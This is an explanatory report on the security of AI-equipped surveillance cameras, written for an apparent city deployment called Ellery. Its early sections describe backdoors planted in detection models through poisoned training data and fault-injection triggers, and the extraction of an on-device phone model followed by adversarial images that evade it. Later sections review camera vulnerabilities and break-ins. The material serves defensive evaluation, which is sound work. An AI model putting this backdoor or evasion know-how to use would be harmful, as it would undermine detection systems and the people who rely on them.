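Reloading the weights from storage clears accumulated errors, but frequent reloading takes time and power, and power is limited on a solar-powered pole. If Ellery's cameras reloaded their models once a night, an error would last at most a day.

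### Backdoors

To plant a backdoor by poisoning, an attacker adds mislabeled pictures containing a chosen trigger, such as a particular sticker on a car, to the training data. The model learns that the sticker means "no vehicle". An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor, because the test pictures don't contain the sticker.

Guyomard and colleagues argue that a backdoor may also survive a model update, because poisoned pictures can stay in the training data and create the same backdoor again. A pattern computed against one version of a model, by contrast, may not work on the next.

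A backdoor's trigger need not appear in the picture. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly how a small hardware fault changes the numbers passing between a network's layers. They then trained the network to give an answer of their choice whenever those altered numbers appeared. The model ran on a common type of microcontroller and classified handwritten digits and small pictures of objects. They triggered the backdoor with an electromagnetic pulse or a brief disturbance of the power supply. Most backdoor detection tools look for a trigger in the picture, which this attack leaves unchanged. The researchers showed that defenders could adapt existing tools, but only by making strong assumptions about the fault.

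This attack requires access to the model before installation and to the device at the moment of the crime. A sticker would be a far easier way to attack a street camera. Hommes and colleagues also list 17 earlier physical fault attacks on neural networks. Those attacks targeted microcontrollers, programmable chips, a memory board and the Intel stick, but no cameras.

Ellery could run each new model and the old one on the same stored footage and investigate any differences before installing the new model everywhere. This would expose a model that had stopped detecting white vans, but not one with a backdoor triggered by a sticker that doesn't appear in the footage.

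### How researchers extracted a model from a phone

Google introduced SafetyCore, a service for Android phones, in November 2024. It runs an on-device model that checks pictures for nudity, and Google Messages blurs any picture the model flags. Guyomard and colleagues extracted the model from a Pixel 6.

This was not difficult. The model was an ordinary unencrypted file in a standard format, which made it easy to recognise among the service's other files. They converted it to a format that suits research and undid the quantisation. The file has to include each scale and offset so that the engine can use the weights, and

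real weight ≈ scale × (stored number − offset)

recovers a close approximation of the originals. They then inferred the model's purpose from the form of its input and output and from its responses to test pictures.

With a working copy of the model, the researchers could calculate small changes to a picture that would alter the model's answer, using a method similar to the search for a printed pattern. They altered three harmless pictures this way and sent them to an Android phone, where the app blurred all three. The same method can stop the app from blurring explicit pictures, but the researchers did not show examples for ethical reasons. They give no success rate for a larger set of pictures. Since all Android devices use the same model, they conclude that the attack would work on any of them.

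A camera's model is harder to fool than a phone's, because someone who sends a picture to a phone controls every pixel, while a person in the street has to rely on a printed pattern. But copying the camera's model may be no harder, and people have already recovered models from a Flock camera.

A stolen model might also reveal the people in its training pictures. Guyomard and colleagues tried to reconstruct typical training images from SafetyCore and failed, probably because the pictures in each category were too varied. This single failure is weak evidence that evasion is the more immediate risk.

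### One stolen camera and 199 others

In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (October 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured how well an attack developed on one device works on others. They altered pictures to fool one copy of a model, then showed them to the other copies. A picture that fools one copy also fools any identical copy. Adversarial training gave no protection in this test because the attacker also had the adversarially trained model.

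Zhang and colleagues' defence gives each device a different version of the same model by adding parts whose effects cancel out, splitting and merging layers, and slightly changing the weights. Its success rate, defined as one minus the attack success rate, averaged 49.19%, so about 51% of the attacks still worked. The rate ranged from 44% to 58% across five attack methods, and the models lost about 3% in accuracy. Retraining a separate model for each device came fairly close, stopping 44% of weak attacks and 30% of strong ones, compared with 57% and 35% for the new method, but it needs much more computation.

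An attack that works half the time sounds like a poor result for the defence, but a network has more than one camera. Suppose that a wanted car passes five cameras, and that its pattern has an independent 51% chance of fooling each one. The chance of fooling all five is

0.51⁵ ≈ 0.03,

or about 3%. The true figure is probably higher, because the versions have a common origin and may share weaknesses. An attacker with several stolen cameras could also design a pattern to work on all of them.

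Attacks developed on the supplier's original model, from which all the versions came, succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 46% for attacks developed on another device's version. Varying the models therefore makes it more important to protect the original, because a thief who stole it from the supplier's offices could undo much of the benefit.

These tests used standard image classifiers and digitally altered pictures, with no cameras or printed patterns. Using varied models would also require the vendor to test and sign 200 files for Ellery instead of one, and small differences in accuracy could mean that the same car raises an alert at one junction but not at the next.

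### Checking the model before and after loading

Secure boot prevents a camera from starting firmware that lacks a valid digital signature from the vendor. It protects the model only if the check also covers the model file, which vendors can ship separately from firmware. Checking the model's signature stops an intruder from swapping in a file the vendor hasn't signed, but the signature shows only who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. If somebody planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the vendor will unknowingly sign the backdoored model. An old model with a known weakness also has a valid signature, so the camera needs to reject versions older than the one it is running.

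Both checks happen before the model runs. Kučerák and colleagues caused collapses by sending a pulse to an idle stick that had already loaded its model, so a check at loading would have found nothing. A camera can instead keep checking a hash, or a simpler checksum, of the weights in memory. Breier and colleagues cite a method, RADAR, that detected 96.1% of attacks on ResNet-18 for about 1% more computation, but it concentrates on the top bits of 8-bit weights. Abumandour and colleagues point out that most such defences leave out the biases, which their attack targets. Hashing every value would close that gap but would take more computation.

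Some hardware rules this out. The Intel stick's software provides no way to read the weights back, so there is nothing to hash. Kučerák and colleagues suggest having the device classify a few known pictures at regular intervals and compare the answers with stored ones. One picture may not be enough. In the milder kind of collapse, the network still gave its original answer on about 23% of pictures, so a single test picture would miss the fault nearly a quarter of the time. With five pictures, the chance would fall to

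0.23⁵ ≈ 0.0006,

or about one in 1,600, if the answers were independent. Comparing the network's raw scores as well as its final answers would catch more. None of this would reveal a backdoor, because the test pictures wouldn't contain the trigger.

A watchdog timer restarts a device that stops responding, but it doesn't catch wrong answers. Running the same model on two accelerators and comparing their outputs can expose small errors, and with three, a majority vote can override a faulty one. Few pole cameras have enough spare power for either setup.

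Other defences try to limit the damage. Some keep the values inside the network within their normal range, but this made no difference to the November attack because 8-bit networks already limit most of those values. Another method runs a smaller checking model beside the main one and repeats the calculation when they disagree. After Abumandour and colleagues attacked both models, this method flagged more than 96% of pictures but couldn't correct them, because it repeated the calculation with the same corrupted weights. The camera would also need to reload its model.

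### Error-correcting memory and encryption

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each small group of data. The common type repairs one changed bit in every 64 and detects two, which suits it to scattered accidental errors. The February pulses changed about 6% of all bits, or nearly four in every 64 on average, which is more than such memory can repair. Researchers have also produced Rowhammer errors in chips with error correction.

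An attacker who knows how the error-correcting code groups the weights can aim several changes at the same group. Rahaman and colleagues simulated this with their 500 chosen changes and a stronger code that could repair four errors in each group of 24 weights. With neighbouring weights grouped together, 22 groups had more errors than the code could repair, and accuracy stayed at 10%. When they used a secret key to scatter the weights among the groups, no group had more than three errors, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

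The method hides its check bits in the least important bits of weights elsewhere in the network, so it needs no extra memory. The researchers assume that errors don't reach the weights that hold the check bits, which may be reasonable for a targeted attack but not for a pulse that hits most of a chip. Their settings for targeted attacks also protect only about a tenth of the model. On a harder task with 1,000 classes, the method repaired every change in the part it protected, but ResNet-18 still scored only 1.5% because some of the 500 changes were in the unprotected part.

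Encrypting each camera's model with its own key makes a copy of the storage chip useless. But the camera has to decrypt the model to run it, and Guyomard and colleagues explain that someone with full control of the device can copy the model as the engine loads it. Downloading the model each time instead of storing it has the same weakness. Encryption therefore depends on secure boot to stop a thief from gaining that control, and on hardware that isolates the key and the decrypted weights from the rest of the system.

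Ellery also has to decide what a camera should do when a check fails. Reloading the model from a signed copy is a sensible first step, because it fixed every collapse on the Intel stick. If the check fails again, the camera could send video without alerts and notify the operators of the reason. An attacker who can make the check fail could then switch off that camera's alerts, so the city should treat repeated failures as a security incident and send someone to look at the camera.

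## Inspections of cameras on sale and in service

How well a particular installed camera would resist an attack depends on its manufacturer's choices, such as where to keep the encryption key. Laboratory experiments can't reveal those choices, so outsiders have to inspect the product itself, usually in one of three ways.

| Inspection | What it examines | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
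| Teardown | One opened device, including its storage, software and keys | Usually the person who opens it | Whatever that person chooses to publish |
| Vulnerability report | A particular flaw in particular versions of a product | The researcher or an employer; some vendors pay rewards, called bug bounties | Usually a catalogue entry with a severity score |
| Commissioned penetration test | The products named in a contract, sometimes with their source code | The vendor | Often only a summary |

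Vulnerability reports are usually listed in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws run by MITRE. Most entries have a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage that would cause. Scores below 4 are low, and scores of 9 or more are critical.

### Gaines's findings and Flock's replies

In early 2025, Jon Gaines, an independent security researcher, told Flock Safety about weaknesses in its devices. Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025), published that May, listed a debugging connection left switched on, passwords and network connection details written into the software, and program code stored without encryption. Flock called the risk low because an attacker would need to reach a device several feet up a pole and know how to debug it. Even then, the company said, the attacker could not get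 footage, because a camera keeps it only briefly after uploading it. Flock saw no need to repair cameras already in service, but it promised software updates and better factory settings for new devices.

On 5 November 2025, Gaines published a white paper collecting the findings. According to Flock Safety (2025), it covered plate readers, gunshot detectors, a processing unit called the Compute Box, the apps on these devices, and Flock's apps in public app stores. *Has Flock Been Hacked?* (van Pelt, 2026), published on a website critical of the company, counts more than 50 findings, of which Flock had registered only four. Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?* reports that Gaines worked on a camera bought second-hand online, got inside it in less than 30 seconds, and could then install any software. In a video about the research, the YouTuber Benn Jordan showed that the camera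 had saved pictures of Jordan with no number plate in view.

The registered flaws vary widely in severity. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47824* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the unencrypted program code a score of 2.0. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59403* (2025) records a score of 9.8 from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for a flaw in the app that handles the camera's feed. The app offered administrative functions without requiring a login, so an attacker could restart the camera or take control of it.

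The 9.8 score is for an attacker who can reach the camera over any network, but the entry describes one on the same local network. Under the scoring formula, that change alone would lower the score to 8.8, and requiring physical access would lower it to 6.8. Even if Flock is right that attackers need physical access, the flaw would rate as medium rather than low.

A severe flaw is not necessarily likely to be exploited. In April 2026, a statistical forecast called EPSS gave this flaw about a 2.7% chance of being used by attackers within 30 days, higher than for roughly 86% of catalogued flaws. The forecast is based mostly on attacks seen on computer networks, so it would tend to underestimate attacks that require physical access to a camera.

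Flock replied to the white paper within a day. It said that none of the weaknesses affected customers' ability to do their public safety work, and that an attacker would need both physical access and close knowledge of the hardware. The first point covers availability but not confidentiality, since a camera can go on photographing every car while a stranger copies its stored pictures.

Flock's security chief gave a fuller answer in March 2026 in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity* (Castaldo, 2026). Castaldo called the findings legitimate but all of low severity, and said that Flock's own staff had already found every one and either fixed it or scheduled a fix. Without naming Gaines, Castaldo wrote that the researcher had acquired the camera illicitly, that it had never gone to a customer, and that it would have installed updates fixing known problems if the researcher had let it connect to Flock's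 cloud.

van Pelt, in *Trust Me, Bro*, replies that buying hardware is not illegal and that Flock has published no evidence of the fixes. Flock says it owns the cameras that its customers use, which may be why it regards one on the second-hand market as improperly obtained. van Pelt also says that Flock disclosed nothing before November 2025, even to customers. That is wrong as far as public disclosure goes, because Flock's alert is dated 5 May 2025, and INCIBE listed one of the flaws on 27 June. The narrower complaint may be correct: van Pelt reports that Iowa's public safety department, a Flock customer, confirmed that it had received no notice.

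Both sides accept that the camera Gaines tested had the weaknesses. They disagree about how many of those weaknesses remained in deployed cameras, and testing a camera that had never been deployed could not settle that.

### The camera taken from a roadside

In September 2026, 404 Media and WIRED published a joint investigation of a camera that had been in service. According to 404 Media's article, *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026), a group calling itself stegan0gram pulled the camera down from above a road and copied nearly all its storage. The group gave the files to 404 Media and to Distributed Denial of Secrets, a transparency non-profit, which passed them to WIRED.

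Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera* reports that two sections of the camera's storage had no encryption, and that one of them contained a key that unlocked another section holding recorded media. Flock had described its cameras as protected by on-device encryption, and the hackers did not get into much of the most sensitive storage.

A stolen Flock camera held 27,321 silent video clips of one or two seconds each, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). Logs covering about 21 days showed that the camera had taken roughly 1.6 million pictures of 50,200 vehicles.

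The camera has detectors for people, vehicles, number plates and bicycles, and it logs each detected person's position in the frame with a confidence score. When WIRED ran the recovered models on test pictures, the models detected a person in an ordinary selfie. They detected people in only 11 of the recovered clips, about one in 2,500, and all of those people were on motorcycles. The clips were recordings of vehicle detections, so this rate does not show how often the camera detects pedestrians.

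The plate detector mistakenly picked out objects such as bumper stickers and a flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag. The investigators found no sign of active face recognition. Flock's servers appeared to read the plates and identify the vehicles, which fits the company's description. However, the camera chose and cropped the useful frames before uploading them, so it runs part of the recognition on board, and the hackers gained white-box knowledge of that part.

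Nobody had been looking for reliability problems, but the logs also contained more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-resolution pictures when the storage was full, along with tens of thousands of related errors, crashes and restarts. If each of the 27,000 errors lost one picture, the camera would have lost under 2% of its output, which might hardly matter because it took about 28 pictures of a typical vehicle. But storage tends to stay full for a while, so the losses may have been concentrated on a few vehicles.

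Flock responded that removing its cameras is illegal, that nobody had reported the findings through its disclosure programme, and that it had too little detail to assess them. The illegality of the removal does not affect what the storage contained, but the removal weakens the chain of custody, because the hackers held the files before any reporter did and Flock could not examine the camera. Even so, faking thousands of clips, weeks of matching logs and a set of working detectors would have taken a lot of effort.

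The clips contradict Flock's claim of May 2025 that someone who got hold of a camera could not reach footage. In a post six days after the investigation appeared, Flock itself acknowledged that thieves had been able to get a limited number of images from older cameras. On the cloud, the evidence favours neither side. The hackers did not break into Flock's servers, and a copied camera can't show how well those servers would resist someone who tried. (Exposed Flock video feeds and stolen police logins are separate matters, because they involve the operating network.)

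Flock's argument that its cameras are hard to reach has also weakened. NPR's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reviewed local news reports and found that people had vandalized cameras in at least 36 states, sawing down or stealing some of them. The review doesn't show what share of Flock's cameras this affected, but a single stolen camera could expose the others if the same key opens their storage. Before signing a contract, Ellery should ask its vendor whether its cameras share a key in this way.

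### The test that Flock paid for

Flock had by then commissioned its own inspection from Bishop Fox, an American security-testing company. From 12 January to 27 March 2026, Bishop Fox examined Flock's cameras, gunshot detectors, Compute Box, mobile apps, drone and police software, and cloud service. Unlike Gaines and stegan0gram, its testers had access to all of Flock's source code.

Flock decides who gets access to test its systems. *Holding Ourselves to the Highest Standard to Protect Community Data* (Castaldo, 2026) lists the conditions, which include professional credentials, liability insurance, an independent audit of the testing company, a non-disclosure agreement and fingerprint checks on every tester. Castaldo justifies these conditions on the grounds that the systems hold criminal justice data. The conditions exclude almost all independent researchers, who can report flaws to Flock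 but get no access to look for them.

Flock published the results on 22 September. *Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026) reports 36 issues, 24 of which Flock had fixed to Bishop Fox's satisfaction.

| Severity | Issues | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | Fixed |
| High | 7 | Fixed |
| Medium | 16 | 13 fixed, 2 partly fixed, 1 left in place |
| Low | 3 | Fixed |
| No severity given | 8 | Not stated individually |

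The eight unlisted issues may be minor remarks, which testers often record without a severity rating. The fixes in the table add up to 25, but only 24 were confirmed, so one was presumably still waiting for its retest.

The unfixed medium-severity issue is the old operating system, Android 8.1, on Flock's first-generation cameras. An independent researcher raised the same general problem in 2025, so the commissioned test supports part of the outside research. Flock decided against replacing the hardware and says its engineers write the security patches. Van Pelt objects that some of the software belongs to the chip maker, Qualcomm, and is not open source, so Flock can't patch it. The public summary doesn't resolve this disagreement.

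Castaldo's main example of a fix is secure boot, which Flock has added to its older cameras. Castaldo says this stops thieves from getting pictures out of a stolen camera. Secure boot would stop a thief who has to run altered software to get the pictures, but it wouldn't by itself protect a key in unencrypted storage from someone who removes the memory chip and reads it directly. In a February post, Castaldo expected testers to use this technique. A city with these cameras should therefore ask whether Flock has also moved the key out of unencrypted storage.

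Customers can download the full report and the retest, but the public can see only the summary. Security Systems News' *Flock Safety engages Bishop Fox to bolster cybersecurity for public safety platform* had quoted a promise to communicate the results transparently. The summary doesn't explain what the two critical flaws were or which products had them. Castaldo's March post, published on the last day of the test, put the risk from Gaines's findings near zero. The critical flaws cast some doubt on that estimate, though they may have been in other products.

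Castaldo adds that nobody outside Flock accessed customer data as a result of the testing. This doesn't rule out earlier access, because a penetration test that finds a way in doesn't show whether somebody had already used it.

van Pelt also questions the testers' independence, reporting that a member of Bishop Fox's board co-founded a security group with Castaldo. That alone wouldn't show that anybody softened the findings, and nine critical or high issues are not a flattering result. The more ordinary limit is that the vendor chose the scope and the summary.

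### Axis: flaws in the software that manages the cameras

The Swedish manufacturer Axis Communications sells cameras to government agencies, schools, airports and large companies. In 2025, researchers at Claroty, a company that sells security for connected equipment, examined the software that manages the cameras rather than the cameras themselves. One program configures fleets of cameras, and another lets staff watch and record the feeds.

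Claroty's *Turning Camera Surveillance on its Axis* describes four flaws in how these programs communicate. The scores below come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Uncover Critical Flaws in Axis CCTV Software*.

| Kind of flaw | Severity score |
|---|---|
| The software trusts data it receives, which lets an attacker run programs on the server | 9.0 |
| Neither side properly checks the other's identity, so someone between them can read and change messages | 6.8 |
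| One route into the server requires no login | 5.3 |
| Someone already on the computer can gain greater privileges | 4.8 |

Combined, the flaws let anyone who could connect to the server run programs on it without a password. The researchers could then watch feeds, shut cameras down and install their own software on every camera the server managed. Installing the software required no flaw in the cameras, because the server normally installs software on them.

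Scoring each flaw separately understates the risk of the flaws combined. Axis Communications scored the worst flaw 9.0, assuming an attacker on a neighbouring network who already has a login. But the missing login check, which rates only 5.3, means the attacker doesn't need a login, and if the server is open to the internet, the attacker doesn't need to be on a neighbouring network either. Under those conditions, the scoring formula gives the maximum of 10.

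Claroty found more than 6,500 servers that exposed this software to the internet, almost 4,000 of them in the United States. The servers gave their owner's network name to anyone who connected, which would help an attacker choose targets. *Turning Camera Surveillance on its Axis*, the slides from Moshe's conference talk, suggests why so many were exposed. Axis's remote-access service keeps servers off the open internet but charges by the amount of traffic, while running the server on site is free. Owners who wanted to reach an on-site server from elsewhere exposed it, believing that its encrypted connection made this safe.

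Only the number of servers was measured, and the number of cameras behind them is a guess. Claroty says each server could manage hundreds or thousands of cameras, which would mean at least 650,000 in total, yet elsewhere it refers to tens of thousands of cameras. The exposed servers also aren't necessarily running a vulnerable version of the software.

Axis released fixes in May and June 2025, announced the flaws on 11 July, and let Claroty present the details on 6 August, according to Security Management's *Latest Disclosure of Camera System Vulnerability*. The fixed versions are Camera Station Pro 6.9, Camera Station 5.58 and Device Manager 5.32. An Axis security manager told the magazine that fewer customers had probably installed them than should have. CISA issued its own warning, *Axis Communications Camera Station Pro, Camera Station, and Device Manager*, in December 2025 and updated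 it in January 2026.

Axis knew of no attack that had used the four flaws, and its *Security Advisory CVE-2025-30025* (2026) repeated this for one of them in January. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because the servers are on customers' premises and Axis would normally learn of a break-in only if the customer noticed and reported it.

Axis also pays outside researchers to find flaws through a bug bounty programme, which grew from 200 researchers to more than 2,000 in a year and a half. The company reviews why its own development process missed the flaws they find. In February, Axis Communications' *Security Advisory CVE-2025-13064* (2026) disclosed another flaw in Camera Station Pro, found by a member of the programme. This flaw is much harder to exploit because it requires a malicious administrator, but it affects versions before 6.14, so a customer who installed 6.9 in the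 summer of 2025 and then stopped updating would have it.

### One camera in hand, one server in reach

| | Stolen Flock camera | Exposed Axis server |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The camera itself | A network connection to the server |
| What the inspection demonstrated | Reading stored clips and copying the detectors | Control of the server and every camera it manages |
| Cameras affected at once | One, unless others share its keys | All those on the server |
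| Chance of notice | High, because the camera disappears | Lower, because the cameras keep working |
| Who installs the fix | Flock, remotely | Each customer |
| Known malicious use | At least one camera copied | None known to Axis |

To take over Ellery's 200 cameras by hand, a thief would have to climb 160 poles and break into 40 patrol cars, and the police would probably notice. An attacker would need only one connection to take them all over through a management server like the one Claroty examined. The theft of a single camera still matters for the rest of the network, because the other cameras run the same detectors.

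The two cases also differ in what outsiders can inspect. Anyone can install Axis's server software on their own computer and attack it without harming anybody, so Claroty could examine the part of the system with the greatest reach. Flock's equivalent is its cloud service, and breaking into that without permission is a crime. Independent researchers have therefore concentrated on Flock's cameras, while the public evidence about its cloud comes mainly from the company and testers it hires. This difference in access partly explains why many flaws have been published in Flock's cameras and few in its cloud.

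Flock can repair its cloud once for every customer, whereas Axis can only publish a fix and urge thousands of owners to install it. A city that buys a hosted system therefore gets faster repairs but gives up independent inspection. Flock's customers can recover some of that inspection, because the company invites them to arrange authorised security assessments of its products. Ellery could ask its own vendor for the same right, preferably in the contract.

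### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

An inspection can prove that a camera has a flaw, but not that it has none. The number of findings is also a poor measure of a camera's security, because a longer list can mean either a worse camera or a more thorough tester. Bishop Fox's 36 issues and the more than 50 in Gaines's white paper come from different products, methods and ways of counting.

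Two inspections of the same product provide more information than one, because their overlap hints at what both have missed. Suppose Ellery hires two teams to test the same camera separately. The first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it finds about a quarter of all flaws, its 15 imply a total of

20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60.

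The two teams have found 30 different flaws out of an estimated 60, so about 30 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

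Castaldo said that Flock's staff already knew about everything the researcher reported. If this is true, it is good evidence that Flock's own list was nearly complete for the devices concerned. But Flock hasn't published that list, so only someone with access to it could check the claim. In Ellery's case, the vendor could show the city its internal list, dated before the outside test began, alongside the testers' report.

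## Break-ins and exposed cameras in operating networks

A flaw in a camera is far more useful to an attacker who can reach the camera from anywhere. The search services Shodan and Censys scan internet addresses and record which devices respond, so anyone can use them to count the cameras on the open internet. Kalbo and colleagues did this in 2019 and found a million cameras and more than 125,000 video servers. About 90% of the devices had login pages without encryption. At least 1.7% still had Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that owners had been able to patch since 2014.

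Newer counts are higher. Paganini (2026), in *21,786 Home Cameras, No Password, No Warning*, reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells private internet connections, found more than three million reachable cameras and recorders in May. The number hasn't necessarily tripled since the count by Kalbo and colleagues, who searched only for devices from well-known manufacturers.

A camera that can be reached from the internet may still have a strong password and current firmware. Censys' *Inside Russia's Camera-Hacking Espionage Campaign* counted 45,386 reachable cameras in the Netherlands in July 2026. About 4% were on machines that appeared to run software with a flaw that attackers are known to have used. For 541 cameras, about 1% of the total, the match was in the camera software itself. Censys treats its figures as a lower bound because they leave out weak passwords and undiscovered flaws. But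 some matches may be wrong, since a manufacturer can repair a flaw without changing the version number that a scan detects.

Of Mysterium's three million devices, 21,786 (0.7%) showed live video without requiring a login. Evidence of misuse is even scarcer. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, checked 1,000 reachable recorders of one kind and found abuse complaints from the previous 90 days against 38 of their addresses. Some of those complaints may concern another device at the same address, and an intruder who only watches the video would not prompt any.

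Most of these devices belong to homes and shops, and none of the counts separates out police cameras, but scans do find police-style equipment. Security researcher Matt Brown found more than 150 plate readers openly streaming video along with each vehicle's plate, make and model, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*.

### Flock's exposed Condor cameras

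404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported in December 2025 that at least 60 of Flock Safety's Condor cameras were open to the internet. Anyone could watch the live picture, download 30 days of recordings, read the logs and change settings without a username or password. Condor cameras pan, tilt and zoom, and unlike Flock's plate readers, they are built to follow people. Benn Jordan and Jon Gaines, who had already examined Flock's hardware, found many of the exposed cameras with Shodan.

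404 Media's reporter checked this by standing under a camera in Bakersfield, California, and watching its feed on a phone. Other feeds showed children on a playground. In Brookhaven, Georgia, a camera zoomed in on a man on rollerblades, who appeared minutes later on a second exposed camera farther down the path. Jordan used the footage and public sources to identify specific people.

Flock Safety said in *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025) that a debugging interface meant only for troubleshooting had been reachable for a time on a very small number of cameras. WPTV obtained an email in which Flock told police departments that it had been using those cameras to test compatibility with mobile networks (*Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*). Flock said it had corrected the fault promptly and told the affected customers.

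The company also said that the interface gave no control over the cameras. 404 Media reports that outsiders could change settings, and WPTV reports that they could delete video. The disagreement may partly be about what "control" means, since steering a camera is different from changing its settings. Deletion would be the most serious of these, because a suspect could have removed evidence.

Flock based its claim that no sensitive information was accessible on a comparison between the footage and what anyone can see from a public road. But a person at the roadside can't go back through 30 days of recordings or watch a whole path at once. Jordan told WPTV that the feeds showed a woman walking alone on a forest trail at 7 p.m.

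### Spying through other people's cameras

In July 2026, the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) warned in *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden* that at least one Russian intelligence service was systematically breaking into internet-connected cameras in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries, and Ukraine. The Russian service runs image-recognition software on the pictures to find military vehicles and their cargo, and so learns about transport routes and arms deliveries. In Ukraine, Russia has used such pictures in attempts to kill soldiers and destroy their equipment. The Dutch services had not seen it use them for attacks anywhere else.

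The warning gives no number of cameras and, as is usual for intelligence services, none of the underlying evidence. Censys' *Hunting Cameras in the Dark* (2026) cites a 2025 advisory in which American and allied agencies said that Russian military intelligence had probably used private cameras near border crossings and railway stations since 2022. MIVD also published that advisory, so it is only partly independent support for the warning. There is little doubt that intelligence services can spy through hacked cameras. Censys notes that Dutch intelligence once hacked security cameras to watch a Russian hacking group.

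Two days after an airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that intruders had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years and sent the pictures to servers in Israel. The report, Srivastava's *Inside the Plan to Kill Ali Khamenei* (2026), attributes this to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Berman's summary, *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (2026), one camera showed where Khamenei's guards parked, and Israeli analysts used the network to work out the guards' addresses, shifts and assignments.

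According to Scientific American, the Associated Press separately reported that hacked cameras had helped to plan the strike, also citing two anonymous sources. The two news organisations may have spoken to the same people. Officials describing a successful operation also have reasons to exaggerate its reach or credit cameras for information an informant supplied, and the CIA reportedly had a human source. The story is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a case that outsiders have examined.

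A smaller version would work in Ellery. A few weeks of pictures from the camera nearest the police car park would show which officers work which shifts and what they drive home.

### Ransom, botnets and footholds

In January 2017, eight days before the presidential inauguration, 123 of the 187 surveillance cameras run by Washington's police were out of service, according to StateScoop's *Romanian woman pleads guilty to 2017 ransomware attack on D.C. police cameras*. Intruders had locked 126 computers connected to the cameras and demanded payment in Bitcoin to unlock them.

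The ransom would have come to about $60,800, or less than $500 a computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Romanian Woman Pleads Guilty to Federal Charges* (2018). The intruders also used a few of the machines to send malicious software to other victims, and investigators found that they were attacking as many as 179,616 other computers. This looks like a mass criminal scheme that happened to catch a police force. The police and the Secret Service restored the system before the inauguration. Investigators found no evidence that the outage had endangered anybody, but a burglar or an assassin with the same access would have timed the outage to suit the crime.

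The Mirai malware spread mainly by trying factory-set passwords and added cameras and recorders to a botnet. Kalbo and colleagues put the number of infected devices at more than 600,000. In 2016, the botnet flooded websites and internet companies with 1.1 terabits of traffic per second. Owners of infected devices might have noticed only a slow connection.

Its descendants are still active, but a case from November 2026 would worry a police force more. TechRadar's *Hackers are using security cameras to break into corporate networks* (2026) reports that intruders entered 13 organisations through exposed GeoVision surveillance software, which runs on ordinary Windows computers. They interfered with the antivirus program and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Huntress, the security company that found the activity, dated it to 8–10 November. Mining mostly uses the victim's electricity and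 slows its computers, but anyone with that access could have searched for police records instead.

### Stolen police logins

Someone who has an officer's password can search a plate-reader network without breaking into anything. In November 2025, US Senator Wyden (2025) and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock for not requiring multi-factor login, in which users need a second proof of identity besides a password. Congressional staff had found at least 35 Flock customer accounts in a public database of accounts caught by password-stealing malware. Jordan had also supplied a screenshot from a Russian-language crime forum in which somebody appeared to be selling Flock accounts.

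Neither finding proves that a stranger used an account, since a seller can lie and a stolen password may be out of date. The letter has better evidence of improper use by insiders. In Palos Heights, Illinois, a federal drug officer ran searches with a local detective's login, and the detective confirmed that sharing it was common in their task force. Because about three quarters of Flock's police customers had joined a shared national search, one login could give access to far more than one city's records.

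Flock made multi-factor login the default in November 2024. Jalopnik reports that 3% of Flock's police customers declined it, or about 150 agencies if Flock had 5,000. Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), says in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that it became compulsory for everyone at the start of August 2026. Langley also said that software for flagging unusual searches had led to reviews associated with the arrests of several officers. A second login step would not have stopped those officers, and it gives less protection against malware that copies the token keeping a browser logged in.

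Flock told Jalopnik that its system has never suffered a real breach. The claim can be true of its servers even if strangers have searched them with valid passwords.

### How intruders got in

| Case | Purpose | Way in | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | Botnet | Factory passwords | It flooded well-known websites |
| Washington, 2017 | Ransom | Not given in the plea announcement | The cameras went dark |
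| Condor cameras, 2025 | None known | No login needed | Researchers searched for open cameras |
| Flock accounts, 2025 | Sale, apparently | Malware on users' computers | A search of stolen passwords |
| Tehran, reported 2026 | Spying | Not public | Unnamed sources, after the killing |
| Russian operations, 2026 | Spying | Default passwords, old firmware, default settings | Intelligence services |
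| GeoVision, 2026 | Mining cryptocurrency | Exposed recording software | A security company |

The table gives a rough idea of the methods but not how common each one is. The best numbers come from a single campaign that the security company Hunt.io describes in *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026). Between 17 June and 22 July 2026, one operator took over about 14,530 devices made by Dahua, a large Chinese manufacturer. Password guessing accounted for 12,324 (85%), flaws public since 2021 for 1,923 (13%), and Dahua's own cloud service for 283 (2%).

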